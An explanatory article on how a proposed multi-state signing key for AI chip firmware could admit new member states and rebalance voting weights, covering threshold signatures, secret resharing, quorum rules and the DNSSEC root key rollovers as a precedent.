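# How new states could join a shared AI chip key and how voting shares could be rebalanced

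## What is a shared AI chip key, and what is a share in it?

A shared chip key arrangement is a proposed agreement under which AI chips would accept new firmware or operating rules only when enough member states had signed them. Firmware is the low-level software that controls how a chip starts and what it will run. The chips are AI accelerators, specialized processors used in data centers to train and run AI models. Developers of the most advanced models need very large numbers of these chips, and the supply chain is highly concentrated, so researchers have considered using the chips to enforce international agreements on AI. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that rival states may have no inspector whom all of them would trust to examine their AI programs closely. A chip that applies agreed rules by itself could take the place of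 such an inspector.

No shared AI chip key exists. Its drafters would have to decide which states hold signing keys and how much each signature counts, and those decisions would become outdated. New states may ask to join, a step called accession. Chip production may also move between countries until the founders' votes no longer match their share of it. Correcting that would require a reweighting, or a change in the members' relative voting weights.

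### How a chip checks a signature

A digital signature depends on two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. To sign a firmware file, the signer runs it through a hash function, which reduces the file to a short fingerprint, and uses the private key to turn that fingerprint into a signature. A chip that stores the public key computes the fingerprint of the file it receives and checks it against the signature. The check succeeds only if the signer had the private key and nobody has changed the file since. The chip needs no secret for this, so an attacker who scanned its circuits would learn nothing that helps to forge a signature. Petrie (2025) cites this advantage in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*.

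Manufacturers already protect chips this way. Secure Boot stops a device from running firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature, and rollback protection stops it from returning to an older version. Nvidia's H100, a common AI accelerator, verifies signed firmware when it starts (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). If Secure Boot works, even the chip's owner needs the manufacturer's signature or a physical attack to load other firmware. One such attack, voltage glitching, disturbs the power supply at the exact moment of the signature check, which can make the chip accept a false signature.

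Whoever signs the firmware therefore decides what the chip will compute. A signed update could stop chips from training any model above a certain size, or block training until the model had passed a safety test. The owner would still have the building, the electricity and the hardware, but could not lift the rule. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concedes that the ability to set such rules gives very strong power over everyone who uses the devices and is easy to use. An owner can avoid an unwelcome update by not installing it, so some designs make the old firmware expire.

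### The flexHEG proposal and the state of the hardware

At present the manufacturer holds this power. The fullest proposal for handing it to several states is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which David Dalrymple originated. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part study of it, published in 2025. In the design that Petrie and colleagues describe, each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure next to a smaller guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through this processor, which can check them against rules in its firmware and block what the rules forbid. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of the secret keys inside. The makers could also have the sensors disable the AI chip permanently.

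Little of this is ready. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI as currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, or speculative. FlexHEG was rated "requires R&D", which means it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. The mechanism closest to a shared chip key is multiparty cryptographic control, in which several parties must sign before a large training run can start. Ansari rated it speculative, reported that no prototype exists, and listed as open questions how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond, and how to select the signatories. The two are only loosely comparable, because multiparty cryptographic control authorizes single training runs and a shared chip key authorizes firmware. Checking several signatures on a firmware file is much easier than building an enclosure that withstands a determined state or forming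 a body of states that can agree on who signs.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, was optimistic in suggesting that compelling prototypes could be ready by the end of 2025 if a consolidated research effort began. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use, but this is far from a sealed processor controlled by several governments. They estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work.

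### Who would sign

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) distinguish agreements in which chips only produce evidence of how their owners used them from agreements in which chips enforce a common set of rules. Only enforcement needs a shared key. Aarne and Petrie trust enforcement less because a state that secretly found a way around the rules could gain an advantage while its rivals' chips stayed bound by them. If every update needed that state's signature, it could also refuse to release its rivals' chips. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on evidence alone would probably be more stable, provided it deals with the risks that led states to sign it.

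In the basic configuration for states that want enforcement anyway, every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs of states, must sign every firmware update, so each has a veto. From here on, "holder" means a state or bloc that controls a signing key or part of one, and "approver" means a holder whose signature every update requires. The makers would put the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor when they assemble the device.

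Requiring unanimity is meant to protect against abuse. If all approvers must agree, no group of them can use the chips to push its own political goals, and a rule passes only when there is a real consensus about a risk. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the approver least worried about risk then sets the level of caution for everyone, and that a larger group is likely to include someone even less worried. Agreement also takes longer with more approvers, which is a problem because the technology changes quickly. Both drawbacks give existing approvers a reason to keep the group small, even if they have no wish to guard their own influence.

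A small group of powerful approvers leaves other countries with little reason to take part. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states form a bloc that acts as a joint approver, which would give them a collective veto equal to a great power's. The bloc would need its own voting rule for deciding when to sign, and that would raise the same disputes over membership and voting weight on a smaller scale.

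The main alternative is a vote. An update would pass with *k* of *n* votes, where *n* is the total and *k* the number required, and states could have different numbers of votes. Even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to bargain for a vote. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept this system unless each had enough votes to block a rule alone. They see no mechanism that could guarantee neutral rules, so a winning coalition could, for example, slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one country, out of political hostility or to force that country to share its technology. A major state that foresaw this would negotiate for enough votes to block rules alone, which would in effect make it an approver.

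The same authors give reasons why this prediction about bargaining might fail. A supermajority able to overrule a single state also checks concentrated power, so states unsure whether they would ever be the one outvoted might accept it. A permanent fallback would also make being outvoted less harmful, because a state that disliked a new rule could let its chips revert to a basic set of permitted uses. But such a fallback would be technically very hard to provide in early versions, and major states would probably not accept an indefinite exclusion from frontier AI research. On balance, the prediction looks sound for states with their own chip industry. A share in the key is a share of control over only the chips that carry it, and Aarne and Petrie note that a state able to make chips independently could gradually leave such an agreement by producing chips without the mechanism.

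### The missing rule for later approvers

It would be technically possible to add a state as an approver some years after the founding, but there is no procedure for doing so. In the update process that Petrie and Aarne describe, an update can change which parties can approve later updates and how many votes each type of update needs, so the keys that a factory installs are only the first list of approvers. But neither that description nor Aarne and Petrie's discussion of approvers sets conditions for admission, a way to apply, or a quorum for the decision. In their overview, Petrie and colleagues say only that the rule-setters could range from a chip's owner to a quorum of states. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) had already listed the implications of changing the voters as a question for future research.

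Without a special rule for changing membership, the ordinary rule for approving updates applies. If all approvers must sign every update, each can veto a newcomer, and none can be removed without signing its own removal. Under *k* of *n* voting, any coalition with *k* votes could admit an ally or expel an opponent, just as it could approve a software fix.

### Two ways to build the key

How a state gets a share depends on what the chip stores. In a key-list design, each chip stores the public keys of all holders and counts their signatures. In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode for this design, the processor computes the fingerprint of the new firmware and goes through its signatures. It skips signers who are not on the list or whom it has already counted, and accepts the update once it finds *k* valid signatures. Every signer counts once in this version. For unequal votes, programmers could store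 a number beside each key and have the processor add up those numbers. Petrie and Aarne leave room for more complex rules of that sort.

In a group-key design, the counting happens outside the chip, which stores a single public key. The holders divide the matching private key among themselves so that none of them has all of it. They use their parts to compute partial signatures, and enough of these combine into one ordinary signature, which the chip checks the same way chips now check the manufacturer's. Cryptographers call this threshold signing. A state with more votes holds more parts, so if there are 100 parts, a state with 30 percent of the votes holds 30.

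The difference matters most when membership changes. Adding a holder in a key-list design requires a new list on every chip. In a group-key design, the chips can stay as they are while the holders carry out a resharing, which gives a new set of holders new shares of the same private key. On some hardware, resharing would be the only way to add a holder. For example, Petrie proposes off-switches with the authorizers' public keys hardwired into the circuit to rule out tampering or mistakes after manufacture, so no later update could add a key.

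In both designs, the access structure is the rule that determines which sets of holders can together produce a valid signature. For example, the rule could be "these three states together, or any four" or "everyone together".

### Weights, quorums and the power to block

Four more terms describe an arrangement with unequal votes. A holder's weight is its number of votes or key shares, given here as a percentage of the total. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) vote by weight in much the same way. The signing quorum is the total weight needed to approve an ordinary update. The amendment quorum is the total weight needed to change the holders, their weights or the quorums themselves. A blocking share is a weight so large that the remaining holders cannot reach the relevant quorum.

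Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different updates, with a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. A key-list chip could enforce both thresholds, because it receives each holder's signature separately. A group-key chip receives the same single signature whether the signers hold 70 or 85 percent of the weight. To enforce a higher threshold for amendments, its makers would have to add a second public key with that threshold, or the states would have to trust one another to observe it.

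As an illustration, suppose five founders, A, B, C, D and E, hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the votes. In this example, the signing quorum is 70 percent and the amendment quorum is 85 percent.

| Founder | Weight (%) | Weight of the other four (%) | Can block a signature alone (quorum 70) | Can block an amendment alone (quorum 85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 | No | Yes |
| B | 25 | 75 | No | Yes |
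| C | 20 | 80 | No | Yes |
| D | 15 | 85 | No | No |
| E | 10 | 90 | No | No |

No founder can block an ordinary update alone. Even without A, the largest founder, the others have exactly the 70 percent they need. But A, B and C can each block an amendment, because each holds enough to keep the others below the 85 percent required.

A and D each fall just short of a veto. Blocking a rule takes more than *n* − *k* votes, although Aarne and Petrie describe *n* − *k* as enough. In this example, that means more than 30 percent (100 − 70) for signatures and more than 15 percent for amendments. A has exactly 30 percent and cannot block a signature, since the other four founders can still reach the quorum. Even a small reweighting could create a veto. One more percentage point, taken from any other founder, would let A block every update, and one more point for D would let it block every change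 in membership.

By Aarne and Petrie's reasoning, A would object to these terms because the other four can impose a rule on it, though only if they all agree, since B, C, D and E together have exactly the 70 percent needed. Any two founders can also block an ordinary update, except C with E and D with E. An amendment needs A, B and C, plus either D or E, so D's 15 percent is worth no more there than E's 10. D's share counts for more in ordinary updates, because A and B can pass one with D's help but not with E's.

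## How can a new state receive a share when the chips are already in use?

Suppose the five founders in the illustrative example above admit a sixth state, F, with 8 percent of the votes, and their own weights shrink in proportion. A falls from 30 percent to 27.6, and A, B and C together fall from 75 percent to 69. The signing quorum stays at 70 percent, so A, B and C could pass an update by themselves before F joined but now need one more signature. But the chips already in data centers still apply the old rules, and how to change that depends on whether they count signatures or check only one.

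### Adding a key to every chip

In a key-list design, F generates a key pair and publishes the public key. The founders put this key and the six new weights into a firmware update and sign it under the old rules. Each chip checks the founders' signatures against its old list, installs the update and uses the new list from then on. Rollback protection stops the chip's owner from restoring the old list.

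A chip may miss the update because it is sitting in a warehouse or because its owner prefers the old rules. It then keeps the old list, which gives F's signature no weight, and still accepts an update signed only by A, B and C, which an updated chip would reject. F therefore has its 8 percent on only some of the chips already made and in use.

With a larger newcomer, updated chips can also accept a rule that chips with the old list reject. If F received 20 percent, the combined share of A, C and D would fall from 65 percent to 52, and with F they would reach 72. Updated chips would accept a rule signed by these four states, but the other chips would reject it until they installed the new list. The founders could shorten this period by making chips stop working without regular updates. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of the interval between updates.

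### Dividing a private key

A group-key design avoids all this because it changes only how the private key is divided. The usual method is Shamir secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

In a small example, the secret is 5, and any two of three holders should be able to use it. Whoever sets up the scheme draws a line with height 5 at *x* = 0 and a random slope, here 3, so *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*. Each holder receives the line's height at a different point. All arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts.

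- Holder 1 receives 5 + 3 = 8.
- Holder 2 receives 5 + 6 = 11, which leaves 0.
- Holder 3 receives 5 + 9 = 14, which leaves 3.

Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out its height at *x* = 0. They multiply each share by a coefficient and add the results. For holders *i* and *j*, the coefficient of *i*'s share is *j*/(*j* − *i*). Holders 1 and 2 therefore use 2 and −1, and get 2 × 8 − 1 × 0 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. A single share reveals nothing about the secret, because each of the 11 possible secrets fits holder 1's share of 8 with exactly one slope.

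To require *k* holders instead of two, we replace the line with a polynomial curve of degree *k* − 1, which takes *k* points to determine. Real keys replace the number 11 with a prime of more than 70 digits. In threshold signing, the holders never compute the secret itself, only their partial signatures.

### Resharing the key with a larger group

*Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* (Desmedt and Jajodia, 1997) showed how the holders of a secret's shares can pass it to a new group with a new threshold without assembling it. One of the paper's motivating cases was an organization, such as the United Nations, that decides by simple majority and keeps admitting members. Each admission changes both the number of shares and the number needed for a majority.

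In this method, each participating holder treats its share as a secret and divides it among the new group. Suppose holders 1 and 2 want to extend the key to four holders, any two of whom should suffice. Holder 1 hides its share, 8, in a line with a random slope, 8 + 2*x*. Holder 2 hides its share, 0, in the line 0 + 5*x*. Each sends every new holder one point on its line, called a subshare. Each new holder then combines its two subshares with the same coefficients as before, 2 and −1.

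| | New holder 1 | New holder 2 | New holder 3 | New holder 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subshare from old holder 1 (8 + 2*x*) | 10 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Subshare from old holder 2 (0 + 5*x*) | 5 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| New share (2 × first − second) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The new shares 4, 3, 2 and 1 lie on the line 5 − *x*, which again has the height 5 at *x* = 0. New holders 1 and 2 can check this with 2 × 4 − 3 = 5. New holders 3 and 4 use the coefficients 4 and −3 and also get 5, from 4 × 2 − 3 × 1. Nobody had to reveal the 8 or the 0, and old holder 3 did not need to take part. Any set of holders that can sign can also reshare. The curves they choose set the new threshold, so if holders 1 and 2 had added a random *x*² term to their lines, signing would require three of the four new holders.

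Old shares cannot be combined with new ones to recover the key. Holder 1's old share of 8 and holder 2's new share of 3 give 2 × 8 − 3 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11, instead of the correct 5. The old and new lines meet only at *x* = 0, so a line drawn through one point from each never gives the right answer. A spy who stole one share before the change and another after it could not use them to recover the key.

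The same effect protects a group whose membership stays the same. In proactive secret sharing, which Herzberg and colleagues described in 1995, the holders replace their shares at regular intervals but keep the same secret and threshold. Stinson and Wei explain in *Unconditionally Secure Proactive Secret Sharing Scheme with Combinatorial Structures* that an attacker then learns nothing about the secret unless they obtain a specified number of shares within a short time. CHURP, a protocol from 2019, refreshes shares in this way and also lets the membership change. States that expect decades of espionage would want to refresh their shares anyway, and they could admit a new state during a refresh.

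The type of signature affects how often a group can reshare its key. Desmedt and Jajodia note that with RSA, an older and still common type, the shares grow longer with every resharing because the holders don't know a number that would keep them short. Signatures based on discrete logarithms, such as the American standard DSS, do not have this problem. Resharing cannot move the chips to a different type of signature, since the private key stays the same. If the states adopted signatures that withstand quantum computers, they would need a new public key on every chip.

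### What the newcomer can check

F receives a number from each participating founder and needs to check that the result is a real share. Desmedt and Jajodia's method gives F no way to do this. *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems* (Wong, Wang and Wing, 2002) added two checks that make it possible.

Both checks use powers that are easy to compute but, with numbers of realistic size, practically impossible to reverse. The small example uses powers of 2 modulo 23 because 2¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. Old holder 1, whose line is 8 + 2*x*, publishes 2⁸ = 256, which leaves a remainder of 3, and 2² = 4. Old holder 2, whose line is 0 + 5*x*, publishes 2⁰ = 1 and 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9. F is new holder 4, with the subshares 5 and 9.

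F first checks that each subshare lies on the line its sender committed to. For old holder 1, 2⁵ = 32 and 3 × 4⁴ = 768 both leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. For old holder 2, 2⁹ = 512 and 1 × 9⁴ = 6,561 both leave 6.

This does not prove that the founders divided their true shares. Old holder 1 could have hidden a 7 in its line instead of the 8. Its subshares would agree with one another and pass, but the new holders would hold shares of the wrong secret, 2 × 7 − 0 = 14, which leaves 3, and their signatures would be invalid. So F also combines the published values for the old shares, using the coefficients as exponents. The result, 3² × 1⁻¹ = 9, matches 2⁵, the public value for the secret. With the false 7, old holder 1 would have published 13, and F would detect the fraud because 13² leaves 8 instead of 9.

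Wong and colleagues have the old holders supply this last public value. In signature schemes based on discrete logarithms, this value is the public key, so F would not have to trust the founders for it and could read it from any chip that carries it.

A founder who opposed the admission could still try to sabotage it with false subshares. Wong and colleagues point out that if the old and new groups have no member in common, the new group cannot immediately tell who cheated and may have to restart with other combinations of old holders. This could take up to two restarts with three holders and a threshold of two, and up to 246 with ten holders and a threshold of five. An accession should be easier because the founders stay. If they keep the public values from the previous sharing, they can calculate what each founder should have published and see who published something else.

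### Turning unequal weights into whole shares

In the example above, every holder has one share. A state with more votes needs several shares. It can only hold a whole number of them, a limit that key-list chips do not have.

The five founders' weights are all multiples of 5 percent, so 20 shares represent them exactly, and 14 are needed to sign. With only 10 shares, B would be entitled to 2.5 and D to 1.5, so the founders would have to round one up and the other down.

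| Founder | Weight (%) | 20 shares | 10 shares, B rounded up | 10 shares, D rounded up | 11 shares, both rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 25 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 15 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Needed to sign | 70 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Pair that can no longer block | – | None | C and D | B and E | None |

If B is rounded up, C and D can no longer block an update together. If D is rounded up, B and E lose the same power. With 11 shares and a threshold of 8, every coalition has the same power over updates as it had with 20 shares, even though the percentages look less accurate. But 11 shares do not suit the 85 percent quorum for amendments. If amendments needed 10 of the 11 shares, D would gain a veto that its weight does not give it, and if they needed 9, C would lose the veto it has. Negotiators would have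 to compare lists of coalitions, because a table of percentages can hide these changes.

After F joins with 8 percent, exact weights would take 500 shares, with A holding 138 and F 40. Rounding to 100 shares gives 28, 23, 18, 14, 9 and 8, and does not change any coalition's power over ordinary updates. Resharing from 14 old shares to 500 new ones takes 7,000 subshares, which a computer can easily handle, so the founders could use exact weights and avoid arguing about rounding. They could also list the winning coalitions one by one instead of using weights, since Desmedt and Jajodia proved that their method also works with a general scheme for such rules.

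### Old shares that still work

In the example modulo 11, old holders 1 and 2 have passed the key on to a group of four. If they kept their old shares, they can still compute 2 × 8 − 0 and get the key, 5, because resharing creates new shares without changing the old ones. So in the last step of Desmedt and Jajodia's protocol, the old holders erase their shares and the subshares they made from them.

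F can verify its own share, but it cannot verify that the other states have erased their old shares, because copying a file leaves no trace. If A, B and C keep theirs, they hold 15 of the original 20 shares and need only 14, so they can go on signing without F. The chips would accept these signatures because the public key is the same and a signature does not show which shares produced it. F might notice an update that it had not signed, and if D and E said they had not signed it either, suspicion would fall on A, B and C. By then the chips might already have installed the update.

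However, not every founder has to be honest. Desmedt and Jajodia show that if *k* of *n* shares are needed, erasing *n* − *k* + 1 of them is enough, because the remaining *k* − 1 are too few. In the small example, two of the three old holders would have to erase their shares. Among the five founders, the holders of 7 of the 20 shares would have to do so, which is more than 30 percent and therefore a blocking share. F would be safe from the old shares if it could rely on A and any one other founder to erase theirs.

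When every approver must sign, as in the basic flexHEG configuration, *k* equals *n*, and the founders could get around the newcomer's veto only if all of them kept their old shares. A single honest founder who deletes its old share is therefore enough to protect the newcomer. The danger grows as the quorum falls, because fewer founders need to keep their old shares. Replacing vetoes with majority voting to make decisions easier thus also makes it easier for the founders to cheat a later member.

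Erasing shares also doesn't help if a quorum of founders has already assembled the whole key, because they would then have a complete copy and no longer need the shares.

### Replacing the key, and the example of the DNSSEC root

The most thorough remedy is to replace the key. All six states would together generate a new private key, which has no old shares, and the founders would use the old key one last time to sign an update that replaces the public key on the chips. F would no longer have to trust anyone to erase old shares. But every chip would need the update, as in a key-list design, and any chip that missed it would still accept signatures made with the founders' old key.

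ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's Domain Name System (DNS), has carried out a replacement of this kind twice. The DNS translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses of computers. Servers called resolvers, many of which belong to internet providers, look up these addresses. An extension called DNSSEC lets resolvers check signatures on the answers, and the chain of signatures starts with a single key for the top level, or root, of the system. Resolvers that check signatures store the public half of this key, much as AI chips would store a group key. ICANN first replaced the root key in 2018, eight years after introducing it.

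*Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) followed the whole process. ICANN published the new key in July 2017, alongside the old one and signed with it. Most resolver software adopts a new key automatically after seeing it for 30 days without interruption. The wait prevents someone who steals the old key from installing a new one at once. A shared chip key could use the same delay to give states time to notice an admission they had not approved.

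ICANN had planned to switch in October 2017. Its planners estimated that, in the worst case, 13 percent of internet users would be unable to reach sites by name. After the 30 days, about 8 percent of the resolvers that reported their keys still lacked the new one, and the figure did not fall. ICANN postponed the change in late September.

The reports were hard to interpret because they did not show how many people relied on each resolver, and many came from a single company's VPN app, which had the old key built in. The company corrected its software in 2018. By the middle of that year, the share of resolvers without the new key was again around 8 percent, as it had been when ICANN called off the first attempt. But researchers had meanwhile concluded that few users would be affected, and ICANN went ahead on October 11, 2018.

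The disruption was small. Müller and colleagues observed 35,719 resolvers through a worldwide network of measuring devices. After the change, 970 of these began to reject valid answers at some point and 747 stopped checking signatures, together just under 5 percent. Not all of these problems came from the new key. Only 359 resolvers, about 1 percent, also sent the root the surge of requests expected from a resolver with the wrong key. Operators seem to have repaired 218 of them within an hour and 138 later, and three still had trouble when the measurements ended. Müller and colleagues found strong evidence that the key change caused the best-known failure, an outage at the Irish provider EIR. ICANN judged that no problem had come close to the level at which it would have reversed the change.

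The larger problem, which nobody had foreseen in the plans, came after ICANN revoked the old key in January 2019. Outdated resolvers began repeatedly requesting the current keys. At two of the 13 root servers, these queries had already risen from 15 million to 75 million a day after the switch, and by March they exceeded a billion a day. One source was a set of virtual machines that a university had left running after a class exercise. The queries fell sharply once ICANN removed the revoked key from the root.

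Revocation did not remove the old key everywhere, either. By late July 2019, almost 39 percent of reporting resolvers listed it as trusted, far more than in the spring. Müller and colleagues traced much of the increase to new installations of software that still included both keys. A system installed after February 20, 2019 had missed part of the 30-day period in which it could have detected the revocation. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that about 3.5 percent of reporting resolvers still had the old key in July 2026, seven years after its revocation.

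The second replacement went more smoothly. ICANN generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. About 500 days later, more than 95 percent of reporting resolvers had it. ICANN switched to the new key on October 11, 2026. Four days later it announced that the switch had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German newsletter report, mentions mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu that could no longer look up signed domains, and a user whose Asus router firmware had only the old key.

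### How far the comparison holds for chips

Both replacements suggest that states could replace a key on many chips already in use without serious disruption, if they publish the new key well in advance. But the current root key came into use about two and a half years after it was generated. ICANN originally intended to replace the key every three years, but the pandemic interrupted its work, and it abandoned a key generated in 2023 because the devices storing it were about to lose their manufacturer's support. If admitting each state required a new key on a similar schedule, a state could wait years for a secure vote.

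Chips would be easier to update than resolvers in some respects. ICANN could not know which resolvers existed or how many people used them. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of AI chips and data centers, which would let the states see exactly where an update was missing. Chips that stop working without regular updates would also be less likely to miss one than resolvers, which can run for years without maintenance.

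Chip owners have less reason to want a new key than resolver operators, whose customers complain when names stop working. The owner of a data center in a founding state might not want the new key at all, particularly if the state's government would rather keep its chips under the old rules. Resolver operators can also turn off DNSSEC checks until a problem is solved, as some may have done in 2018. The owner of a sealed AI chip could not turn off its checks, so a failed update might leave expensive hardware idle.

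The old key is also more dangerous on chips than on DNS resolvers. Some resolvers still trust the root key from 2010, but this does little harm because ICANN deleted the private half in 2019. Founders who kept their shares of an old chip key could keep signing for every chip that still trusted it, including chips that were in storage during the change and chips from a factory that kept installing the old key. The fresh key protects F only on chips that have received the update.

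### Making erasure believable

Other remedies leave the chips unchanged and try to make it credible that the founders have erased their old shares. The founders could keep their shares in hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key without releasing it. The modules would carry out the resharing and then erase the old shares themselves. This would reassure F only if the shares had been inside such modules since the founding and F trusted modules that others built before it joined.

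Aarne and Petrie consider a similar question of trust for the guarantee processors on AI chips, but their answers do not transfer well to key modules. They suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices. Sampling one in a thousand, for example, would give a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. A few states would need perhaps a few dozen key modules, so F would have to inspect a large share of them to learn much. Aarne and Petrie also suggest having rival blocs each build one layer of the protection, which outsiders could trust as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude. But F's worry is that the founders will collude against it. Rival layers would help most if the rivals together held a blocking share and remained rivals.

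Witnessed destruction is less technically demanding. The root key again provides a model. ICANN's key management arm, IANA, uses the key in ceremonies about four times a year, with outside representatives taking part. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the destruction of two key-storage modules in April 2026 and another two in August, and the deletion of the previous root key on April 29, 2027. Observers can confirm that known copies are gone but cannot rule out a copy that nobody told them about, so the record of copies has to begin when the key is generated. A single organization can provide such a record by working in front of witnesses. It is harder to imagine a military power letting foreign observers follow its share of the key for twenty years, although it would be enough for founders with a blocking share to agree.

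A newcomer could use both methods. Resharing would let it sign for every existing chip almost immediately, but the founders might still be able to sign without it. Later firmware updates could install a fresh key, removing that risk on each chip as it is updated. Chips with the public key hardwired into the circuit, as in Petrie's off-switch design, could never receive the fresh key. For as long as those chips remained in use, F would depend on the founders having erased their old shares.

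## What quorum may change the holders and their weights?

The founders have to agree to admit F before it can receive a share. In the illustrative arrangement, that takes 85 percent of the weight, while an ordinary update takes 70 percent. C holds 20 percent, so under the written rules nobody can admit F or expel C without C's signature. But A, B and D together hold exactly 70 percent, and on many chips that would be enough to admit F and expel C.

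### Why 85 percent may be only a promise

In a group-key design, any set of holders that can sign can also reshare the key. A, B and D could therefore use Desmedt and Jajodia's method to divide the private key among any states they chose, with new weights and a new threshold. The chips could not detect the change. If the founding treaty required 85 percent for such a step, A, B and D would have broken the treaty, but C could only protest or retaliate.

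Being left out of the resharing hurts C even though A, B and D could already pass any ordinary update without it, because coalitions change. Before the resharing, C could pass an update with A and B, or with B, D and E, and it could block one with D's help alone. If D fell out with A and B, D could turn to C. Once A, B and D have reshared the key without C and erased their old shares, C's shares are useless to any partner.

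A key-list chip can in principle enforce both quorums, but the rule that a new list needs 85 percent is also code. If an ordinary update can replace that code, A, B and D can sign an update that lowers the 85 percent to 70 or removes C's key. The real amendment quorum is then the smallest weight that can replace the signature-counting code, whatever number the treaty sets.

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) uses a gap of this kind in California law as an example of an unstable rule. Until 2000, school bond and tax measures needed two-thirds of the vote, but voters could change that requirement through a ballot proposition, which needed only a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55 percent. It passed with 53.4 percent of the vote, too little to approve a school bond even under the new rule.

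### A separate root key

To make the higher quorum binding, the chip's designers would have to put the check on the list of holders where ordinary updates can't change it. The first code a chip runs when it starts can be permanently fixed in the circuit at the factory. This start-up code could require 70 percent of the weight to accept ordinary firmware but 85 percent, counted from a separate set of root keys, to accept a new list of holders. If A, B and D then signed an update that removed C's key from the list, the chip would reject it.

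Carmakers already use two levels of keys. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on the security modules in cars, describes a root key, controlled by the manufacturer, that authorizes one or more intermediate keys, which sign the firmware. With a shared chip key, the same states could hold keys at both levels, with a higher threshold for using the root key.

A root key gives less protection in a group-key design. Suppose each chip stores one public key for firmware, whose private half needs 70 percent to use, and a root key that needs 85 percent and can replace the firmware key. A, B and D cannot replace the firmware key, but they can still reshare its private half without C, and the chips will accept the resulting signatures. The founders could limit the damage by giving each firmware key a short life and using the root key to authorize the next one. However, any one of A, B or C could then halt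 every chip by refusing to authorize a new key before the old one expired. A key list avoids this problem because the chip itself stores the list of holders.

The higher quorum also makes accidents more serious. If A, B or C lost its root key or stopped answering, the other four could not reach 85 percent. Nobody could ever change the list on the existing chips again, although ordinary updates would continue.

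### Approval by the old and the new holders

The root keys have to change when F joins, so the permanent code should contain the rule for replacing them, and the keys should be stored in memory that the code can rewrite. The Update Framework, a specification for securing software updates, has such a rule. Each device comes with a trusted root file that lists the keys and the number of signatures required for each kind of decision.

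A new root file must be signed by a quorum of the keys listed in the old file and a quorum of the keys listed in the new one. If version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, then version 2 must carry at least two signatures from keys listed in version 1 and at least three from keys listed in version 2. The files are numbered consecutively, and a device with version 1 must check versions 2 and 3 before it can accept version 4. A chip that had spent years in a warehouse could therefore trace each change of holders from the list installed at the factory.

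For a software project, the second set of signatures mainly shows that the new keys work, but for states it would amount to ratification by the future members and could change the outcome. After F joins with 8 percent, A, B and C together hold 69 percent, D has 13.8 and E has 9.2. Suppose a founder's signature counts toward both the old and new totals, and both must reach 85 percent. Under the old weights, A, B and C need either D or E. Under the new weights, they need two of D, E and F. If E opposes the admission, A, B, C and D have 90 percent of the old weight but only 82.8 percent of the new weight, so F must also sign.

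If all five founders agree, they have 92 percent of the new weight and could add F to the list without F's signature. If a treaty relied on that signature to prove that F consents or has a working key, it would have to require the signature separately. Double approval also does not protect a small founder from expulsion. D holds 15 percent, so the other four have exactly the 85 percent required under the old list and all the weight under the new one.

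*Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, a proposed extension to the framework, would let the holders of a lower-level key sign its replacement with their old keys, without the root's approval. This would be convenient for a software project that keeps its root keys offline, but among states it would restore the original problem, because the holders of 70 percent could again choose their own successors.

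The strict version of the rule still has two weaknesses. First, attackers could steal enough root keys to meet the threshold. The Update Framework describes safe recovery from this as nearly impossible, and the owners would have to deliver new root keys outside the normal update system, which a sealed chip may not allow. Second, the founders who signed a version 2 of the list that includes F could also sign a version 2 without F and install it on chips they had hidden.

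Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar trick with firmware and suggest a possible defense. Each approver's private key could be kept in its own guarantee processor, which would add a serial number or time stamp to everything it signed and refuse to sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details to further research.

### Keeping the current list in force

Root files under The Update Framework expire, which limits how long an attacker can hide a newer version from a device. Expiry would also stop a data center's owner from keeping the old list of holders forever. But if renewing the list required 85 percent of the vote, A, B or C could let it expire and demand concessions from everyone else.

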